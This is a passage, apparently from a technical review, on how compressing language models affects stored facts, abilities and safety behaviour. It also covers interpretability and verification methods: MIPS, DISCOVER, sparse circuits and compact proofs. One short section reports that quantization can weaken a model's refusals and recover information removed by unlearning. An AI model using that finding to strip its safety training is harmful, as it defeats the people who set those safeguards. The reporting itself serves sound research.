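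For a 7-billion-parameter model filled to capacity, the two higher estimates imply the following:

| | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | 14 billion bits | 25.2 billion bits |
| Smallest possible file | 1.75 GB | 3.15 GB |
| Largest lossless reduction from 14 GB | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |

A 4-bit version takes 3.5 GB, just above the higher limit. A 3-bit version takes 2.6 GB, but if the original model stores 3.6 bits of facts per parameter, the 3-bit version would have to lose at least a sixth of those facts.

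This counting argument is less strict for factorization and pruning. A model with half the parameters at 16 bits each still takes up 7 GB, which is in principle plenty of room for the same facts. But a model of that size would normally learn only about half as many facts, so to keep them all, a compression method would have to store more in each parameter than training does. Low-dimensional structure doesn't remove this difficulty, because unrelated facts have no shared pattern to exploit.

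Nobody has measured how much of their capacity for storing facts deployed models use, but there are enough facts to fill it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize everything in Wikidata, a public database.

Real methods can also lose facts well before they reach the limit. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Linger and Lose* that quantizing a full model to 4 bits after training loses more than half of its stored facts, even though 4 bits would be enough to hold them. They also trained models with low-precision weights from the start. A 25-million-parameter model with three possible values per weight stored one eleventh as many bits as the 16-bit version, but its perplexity was only 1.58 times as high, which hid the loss. They traced much of this loss to unstable training, and a different learning-rate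 schedule raised the capacity 2.7-fold.

### The learning coefficient

Rank describes one matrix at a time, and a count of facts describes the data. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, instead asks how much the weights as a whole can vary before the loss rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as

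V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The low-loss region is a disc, and its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In general, d weights that all matter give λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers it.

The coefficient also measures redundancy that has no fixed directions. If the loss is w₁²w₂², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, which no single line contains, and λ is again ½.

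Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ with compression. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a code exists whose leading cost for describing a model learned from n examples is λ log n. A less formal argument about rounding then gives the precision needed to keep the extra loss below ε:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 0.01, this is 3.3 bits if every weight matters and 0.7 bits if λ is a tenth of d.

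One experiment tested the relationship on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. It compared estimates of λ with the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by at most 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision needed rose linearly with λ, and the fit explained 98% of the variance. The link was weaker for SVD truncation. In the largest model, the fraction of parameters needed stopped rising late in training while λ continued to increase.

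The 98% figure overstates the evidence from these fits, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate with anything else that grows steadily. A loss increase of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65, which is large for practical use. Estimates of λ depend on the settings used to compute them, and its true value in a large transformer is unknown. The theory defines redundancy better than rank does, but it does not yet give a reliable minimum size for a particular model.

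### What average scores hide

If 2% of a test's questions concern rare facts and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 20%, the average score falls by only 1.2 percentage points. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) looked for patterns in such losses. They damaged eight language models in seven ways, including pruning, quantization, random noise and the removal of random layers, and tested them on 16 tasks.

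Tasks with short answers failed in much the same order whatever the type of damage. Within each model, the order under pruning and quantization had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Tasks failed earlier when the right answer had a smaller margin over the alternatives in the original model. Within a task, models lost rare answers first. For example, they got a country's capital wrong sooner when the country and capital appeared together less often in a large collection of text.

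One reason to expect compression to remove rare answers first is that activation-aware methods favor directions with a large average squared activation on the calibration data. A direction in which the activation has size 10 for one token in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to that average, while a direction with an activation of 0.2 on every token adds 0.04. If W stretches both equally, the method will drop the rare direction first. But calibration data can't be the whole explanation, because adding random noise also removes rare answers first and uses no calibration data. Rare facts may also be stored less securely.

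*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 35 compressed versions of six models. Broad academic knowledge usually survived better than detailed knowledge about particular characters and people. The gap was modest with quantization and wider with pruning.

Wang and Bagci also found that models lose the ability to produce an answer before they lose the ability to choose it from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same problem in pruned models, which often still pick the right option but can't answer the question when a user asks it directly.

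This complicates the conclusion by von Rad and colleagues that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning. Their knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so guessing earns points. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects with four options per question, pruning half of Llama's weights with Wanda reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%. After subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn from both scores, the pruned model retains 43% of the original performance, compared with 66% before the correction. On the word problems of GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing, it retains 25%. Reasoning still declines more than knowledge, but the gap is much smaller than in the uncorrected scores.

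The shared order didn't hold for long answers, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. With GPTQ quantization, the order in one model did not predict the order in another. Where the order did hold, Wang and Bagci used it to predict a compressed model's accuracy on twelve tasks from measurements on four others. Their typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 if they assumed that every ability declined equally.

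The choice of calibration data can change which abilities a model loses in pruning. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated pruning on reasoning problems instead of general web text, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%. But automatic tests can miss damage that people notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a comparison in Japanese in which benchmarks showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human raters reported a drop of 16%.

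### Safety behaviour

Ability tests don't measure whether a compressed language model still refuses the dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. Von Rad and colleagues scored 17 compressed models on resisting manipulation, refusing misuse and not refusing harmless requests. The correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04. GPTQ kept over 99% of the knowledge score in both main models but only 84% of the safety score in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Pruning half the weights with Wanda left Llama's safety score unchanged but reduced Qwen's to 77% of its original value, even though Qwen kept more of its knowledge.

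*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. Leaving a few components uncompressed may not preserve refusals. In the vision-language models studied in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the refusal rate was 32.5% after pruning the 30 components that seemed most important for safety and 32.6% after pruning random components.

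Quantization can also undo deliberate changes to a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed. This can happen when the removal changes each weight only slightly. If training moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3. Safety fine-tuning may be vulnerable for the same reason, since it too can consist of many small weight changes.

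## Rewriting a network as a small circuit, equation or program

A compressed language model is still a list of billions of numbers, which nobody can check by reading. Some researchers have tried to turn a network's compact structure into something people can read, such as a short program, a symbolic equation or a circuit with a dozen parts (a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable behaviour). It is then hard to show that the readable version matches the network.

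### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that converts a trained network into a Python program automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. At each step t, the network updates a hidden state h, a vector that holds whatever it needs to remember, and computes an output y from it:

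hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current item, and f and g are small multilayer perceptrons. MIPS has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged, so MIPS can choose coordinates in which many weights are zero or one.
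3. Convert the hidden states into bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas for f and g in terms of those bits or numbers, and put them into a Python loop.

In one task, the network adds two binary numbers and receives one bit from each at every step, starting with the ones column. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its two-dimensional hidden states, they saw four tight clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with two bits, the output and the carry. The network therefore behaves like a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. With four states and four possible pairs of input bits, the table has 16 rows. MIPS found two formulas that reproduce it. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the previous carry and the two inputs) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

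The program adds by the column method taught in schools. To add 3 and 3, or 11 and 11 in binary, it starts with the two 1s in the rightmost column, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The second column now has three 1s, including the carry, so it outputs 1 and carries 1 again. The third column has only the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 110, which is 6.

Hidden states that encode whole numbers form a regular grid instead of a few clusters, and MIPS has to find the grid's spacing. For example, the positions 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. The simplification in step 2 makes the resulting programs much easier to read. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 190 and 480, whereas the simplified version stores those five numbers in five variables and adds them up.

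MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. More than a third of these only copied or added recent numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues excluded tasks that the networks couldn't learn, so MIPS's 30 failures came from converting the networks into programs, not from training them.

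The paper identifies two main causes of MIPS's failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid, which put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks did not behave like finite-state machines. For example, they used continuously varying quantities to find the most frequent number in a list. MIPS also failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, although it succeeded in base 2.

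Another obstacle to larger tasks is that MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters. There are 24 possible assignments with two bits, 40,320 with three and about 21 trillion with four.

### An equation for lists of letters

MIPS works only when the hidden state consists of a few bits or whole numbers. An activation in a language model can hold much more, including several words and their order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DISCOVER to test whether such activations follow a simple equation.

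If a network represented a list by adding up one vector per letter, CA and AC would get the same representation. The equation therefore pairs each letter, called a filler, with its position, called a role. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the representation of the whole list is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the letters A, B and C, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent first and second place. C in first place gives (3, 0) and A in second place gives (0, 1), so CA is (3, 1). Likewise, AC is (1, 3). The matrix W then mixes the coordinates. If W is the earlier matrix, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and b is zero, CA becomes (19, 17) and AC becomes (17, 19). The coordinates no longer show the letters directly, but applying the inverse of W recovers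 them.

McCoy and colleagues first applied this to recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. In these networks, an encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder writes the list backwards using only that vector. Ten such networks all had perfect test accuracy. McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to each encoder's vectors, then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the equation's vectors instead.

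When the role specified a letter's position from both ends of the list, every decoder still reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left or ignoring position did badly. These failures show that the equation cannot fit just any representation. The version that counts from both ends describes about 321 million possible lists using 26 letter vectors, 21 role vectors, W and b.

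A network could still have memorized a separate vector for each letter in each position. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left out some combinations, such as C in third place, when fitting the equation. For most of the networks they studied, the equation still predicted the representations of lists with those combinations far better than it could have if each combination had an unrelated vector.

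### Replacing a language model's activations

McCoy and colleagues then applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to solve arithmetic problems and logical syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite English sentences in three ways, such as from active to passive. For each task, they fitted one equation per layer. They then replaced the activations for every token of the problem, at all 25 layers, with the values given by the equations.

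The model's accuracy barely changed. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. GPT-OSS originally scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on turning sentences into the passive and over 96% on the other four tasks.

We can also use the equation to edit one part of a problem inside the model. For example, the answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. If we subtract the equation's vector for 3 in its position and add the vector for 8, the model should answer −34. This kind of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. This is good evidence that the model uses the parts the equation identifies.

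However, the equation needs the role of each token as an input, and McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task to supply it. In the Python task, for example, a role might be "second letter in the list assigned to x". Working out that role is part of understanding the program, and the parser does it outside the equation. GPT-OSS also still computes the answer with its own layers. The equation describes what the activations contain but not how the model produces or uses them.

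The equation can also be more regular than the model. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its final full stop. With real activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 71% of complex sentences exactly. With the equation's approximations of those activations, it reproduced 96%, although it was not trained on any approximations. They conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately. A more regular version may be a better explanation of the model, but it is a worse basis for a proof because it leaves out irregularities that could cause the model's errors.

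### Transformers with nearly all weights at zero

A network may be easier to read if training has already simplified its connections. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, explains that in a dense model, which has few zero weights, large weights can connect parts that never interact on real text. This makes it hard to tell which connections matter.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, therefore trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

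A sparse matrix does not have to be low-rank. In the 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix, only one entry in 1,000 is nonzero, but the rank is 1,000. These models are compact because they have few connections, but they may still use many directions.

The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues made 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average activations. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They selected the nodes to keep with an optimizer that minimized a combination of the task loss and the size of the circuit. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

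### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
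2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, however much text comes in between. It copies the value of the second neuron to the current position.
3. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value makes it choose a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the circuit's nine edges. Gao and colleagues therefore hope people could eventually find such circuits by following the connections, without a task to guide them. This would be harder with their circuit for closing nested lists, where six channels have 283 connections.

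That circuit decides whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model fails this way, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting a previously unknown error is stronger evidence for an explanation than only reproducing correct answers.

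### The cost of sparse weights

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code, which makes the sparse model easier to read. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. As with pruned models, scattered zeros save little time.

Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrinks its circuits but reduces its ability. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its ability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

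*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Removing weights after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but did not do the same for its computation.

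Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

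### Does the circuit match the model?

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both removal tests. But a circuit can pass both and still give different answers from the model, because the pruning optimizes for correct answers rather than for matching the model's.

For example, suppose a model outputs a double quotation mark when s + n is positive and a single one when it is negative. The signal s is +1 when the right answer is double and −1 when it is single. The disturbance n is zero for 80% of inputs and +2 or −2 at random for the rest. The model is right 90% of the time. Freezing n at its average, zero, leaves a circuit that is always right. Deleting s reduces the model's accuracy to chance. The circuit therefore passes both tests, but its answer differs from the model's on the 10% of inputs that the model gets wrong.

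In February 2026, the post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported a replication of the main results and evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In one part of this test, researchers replace the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of with a fixed average. In the example above, this would bring back the disturbance n and reveal the errors.

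### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Even a strict test on sample inputs doesn't show that a circuit matches the network on other inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this for small image classifiers with a formal verifier. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that gives both the same image. The verifier then tries to prove that their output scores differ by at most a tolerance δ for every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. To find a circuit, they start with the complete network and try deleting one part at a time, keeping a deletion only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

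They compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on samples. The parts were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. Each method produced 100 circuits per dataset.

| Images | Average parts, sampling | Average parts, verifier | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
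| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with the verifier hold over the whole region, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail somewhere close to the images used to find them.

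This comparison fixed the deleted parts at zero. Hadad and colleagues also required the circuit to agree with the network when the deleted parts take any values that inputs in the region can produce, which addresses the weakness of freezing them at an average. Only 33–63% of the circuits found by fixing deleted parts at zero or at their average met this requirement.

A circuit that is guaranteed to agree with the network may not be as small as possible. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by exclusive-or, and their outputs are x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Deleting one copy breaks the circuit, but deleting both does not, so a search that deletes one part at a time stops without finding the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they give conditions under which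 that is true. Even then, a different circuit could be smaller than the one the search finds.

These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the guarantee covers only small regions around particular images. The method also identifies which filters matter, but not what they do.

### Replacing a network or explaining it

Michaud and colleagues translated their binary-addition program into Dafny, a language with automatic proof checking, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-bit numbers. The proof covers the deployed system if an engineer replaces the network with the program, but it covers the network itself only if someone also proves that the network and the program give the same outputs.

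Checking that the network matches the program is easy for ten-bit addition, because there are only about a million pairs of numbers and a computer can run the network on all of them. For numbers of any length, one could draw a small region around each of the four clusters of hidden states, then prove for each of the 16 combinations of a region and a pair of input bits that the network outputs the right bit and moves to the right region. If the network also starts in the right region, it must agree with the program at every later step. No method this simple is available for language models, because their activations do not fall into a few clusters.

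A circuit that only approximates the network can be enough to verify a property that holds with some margin. If the circuit always scores the right class at least 1 point above the others, and none of its scores differ from the network's by more than 0.2, then the network scores the right class at least 0.6 above the others. But the verifier must analyse the complete network to prove the 0.2 bound, so for a single property it may be simpler to verify the network directly. The circuit is more useful for proving many properties over the same region of inputs.

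None of the three approaches yet gives a readable replacement for a useful language model. Answering a question with the equations from DISCOVER still requires GPT-OSS. A weight-sparse transformer can run on its own, but its circuits explain its behavior on only a few narrow tasks, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that large parts of these models' computation remain unexplained. For now, these descriptions are mainly useful for predicting errors, as with the nested lists, and for guiding proofs about the original network, as researchers have tried to do for the accuracy of a small transformer.

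## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from its structure

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but the computation it takes grows with the number of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether knowing how a small transformer works makes a shorter proof possible.

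### Finding the largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head, no perceptron layers and 32-dimensional activations. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and each network trained on 384,000 random ones. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

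At the last position, the network gives each of the four numbers an attention score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. It then uses these weights to average four lists of output scores, one list for each number in the input. The candidate with the highest average is the answer. Training produced two steps:

1. The network attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 raises the attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The number 50 therefore gets about 41 times as much weight as 47.
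2. The network copies the number it attends to, by giving that number the highest output score. This fails for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

The attention scores form a 64 by 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. Their ratio averages 620 over the 151 networks. Along the strongest direction, the score barely depends on the last number and rises steadily with the number attended to, so this one direction accounts for almost all of the first step. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, since setting the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero left the average accuracy at 99.9%.

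### Assuming the worst about the rest

The two steps leave out many small effects. In a removal test, researchers would delete these effects or fix them at their average, but a proof must cover every value they can take, so Gross and colleagues assume the most harmful one.

For example, suppose the two steps put the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival, and two unexplained terms can each change this lead by up to 2. The lead is then at least 1, so the network must be right. If each term could change the lead by up to 3, the bound on the lead would fall to -1, and the proof would have to count the input as an error even if the two terms never both lowered the lead by 3 on the same input.

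Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program's output never exceeds a network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is a run of that program on one network. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of operations in the run. Their theorems assume exact arithmetic, and they leave the rounding errors of real computers to future work.

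### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that mixing several smaller numbers can't harm the output more than repeating the worst of them. For the input 60, 12, 30, 7, for example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right if it is also right on every input that has 60 as its largest number, 7 as its last, and at most one other number, either 12 or 30. The program then only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number, assuming the worst order for each. This leaves about 179,000 cases. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

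A proof that is even shorter can't check every such combination, so it uses the fact that attention falls steeply for smaller numbers. In one of the networks, attending to a number usually puts it at least 7 points ahead of the other candidates, while attending to a smaller number can add about 43 points to a wrong candidate. A number just below the largest gets 1/3.4 of the largest number's weight, so it could add 12.6 points to a wrong candidate and change the answer. A number three below the largest gets 1/41 of the weight, which reduces its effect to about 1 point. The program can therefore treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a single worst case. It counts an input as an error if the second-largest number is closer than that, and such inputs make up about 7% of the total in this network.

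| Proof | Operations | Accuracy certified | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention matrix and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of the attention matrix | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

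The direct path in the table is the effect that the last number has on the output without going through attention. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

Half of the 70% depends on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one term is roughly y and another is roughly −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. Their sum is always close to zero. But if the program finds the worst case of each term separately, it gets 0 for the first and −63 for the second, as if y could have two values at once. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one term to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies only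 34.9%.

Because one attention direction dominates by a factor of 620, replacing the attention matrix with a low-rank approximation in principle reduces the computation needed to check that part of the proof. The total number of operations did not fall, however, because the copying step still requires multiplying out a full 64 by 64 matrix. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound this step with less computation, and they do not fully understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through a 32-dimensional space.

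The methods are more useful for longer inputs. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy on average in less than two minutes.

### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that the program still has to look up or compute case by case. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Unlike rank, it depends on the explanation as well as the network. Brute force treats the transformer as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof replaces this table with three 64 × 64 tables and two much smaller ones, about 2¹⁴ numbers in total.

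Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter, but they certified lower accuracy because the explanations they relied on were only approximately true. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, this explained about 41% of the variation between networks.

### Why small errors add up

The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest directions from each, what remained looked like random noise. In one network, the product of the four remainders can change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. The score rises by about 7 on the same scale from one number to the next, so this error is harmless. Multiplying out the matrices shows this, but a shorter proof has to avoid the multiplication.

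| Method | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Bound the product after multiplying out only part of it | 5.7 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Bound the product one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is quick to compute. But an error of 2,732 would be equivalent to changing a number by about 390, and the numbers only go up to 63, so the guarantee would be useless.

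These bounds are too large because they assume each matrix's output points in the direction the next matrix stretches most. The earlier matrix W stretches (1, 1) ninefold and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A matrix V with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5) leaves (1, 1) unchanged and stretches (1, −1) ninefold. Applying W and then V stretches every input exactly ninefold, but multiplying their largest singular values gives a bound of 81. If we apply the pair twice, the true factor is 81 and the bound is 6,561.

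We can prove a better bound for W and V because we know their directions. Matrices that look like noise may have no description shorter than the matrices themselves that rules out the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. If so, worst-case bounds will loosen with every added layer, even if the actual errors stay small.

### A nonlinear layer as numerical integration

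The transformers for finding the largest number have no perceptron layers, which contain many of a language model's weights. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer, with ReLU activations, in networks that add numbers mod 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the numbers on a circle, but had checked what the layer does only by running it on every input.

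In these networks, attention averages the points for a and b on each circle. The average lies in a direction θ halfway between them, so the angle for a + b is 2θ, and the ReLU layer has to double θ.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ. The neuron outputs ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), up to a scale factor, and it raises or lowers the score of a candidate at angle γ in proportion to cos(γ − 2φ). In the network they examined most closely, the output angle was almost exactly twice the input angle, and the neurons' angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

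∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ)

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when γ equals 2θ, which is the right answer.

This account also gives an error bound. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the linear x/2 term is easy to handle separately. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle with the right height at one point can be wrong elsewhere by at most twice the distance from that point. Adding up these errors takes one calculation per neuron, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

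For the network's four main frequencies, the bound was 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is 11 to 16 times too large because it ignores cancellation between neighbouring rectangles, so the compounding problem appears even within a single layer. The bound also covers only the error in the layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

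The account does not fit every network. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. Yip and colleagues checked individual frequencies in those 100 networks, and the actual error was under 10% in 82% of cases. The median bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that doesn't use the integral.

The work also revealed how the model handles a and b when they are on nearly opposite sides of a circle, which the earlier account had missed. Their average is then close to the centre and gives only a weak signal, but most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, usually twice their main one, which strengthens the right answer in these cases.

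### Choosing between two explanations

Compact proofs can also test competing explanations of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) trained 100 networks to combine two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier groups had proposed different explanations of how such networks work, and the paper proposed a third that combines them.

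In this account, the neurons use small sets of vectors that the rearrangements permute, such as five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors, so this set requires 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons. Networks learn the first representation much more often, which the number of dimensions alone would not have predicted.

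An idealized network built this way treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so a single run gives the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest score for every pair. The program then bounds the difference between the real and idealized networks and certifies each pair whose margin exceeds this bound. This takes 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but the guaranteed accuracy was almost zero for about half. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such departures.

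One of the earlier explanations, based on sets of rearrangements called cosets, certified 0% accuracy for every network. Its proponents had supported it by changing activations and observing the effects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those tests on a network where the coset explanation cannot be right, and the results still supported it. A successful proof is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than such tests, though failure is weaker evidence against one because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and also judged compact proofs promising.

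### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is now trying to avoid compounding errors. Its researchers assume that the unexplained parts of a model are unrelated unless there is a known reason for a connection, rather than assuming the worst case, so their method produces an estimate instead of a guarantee.

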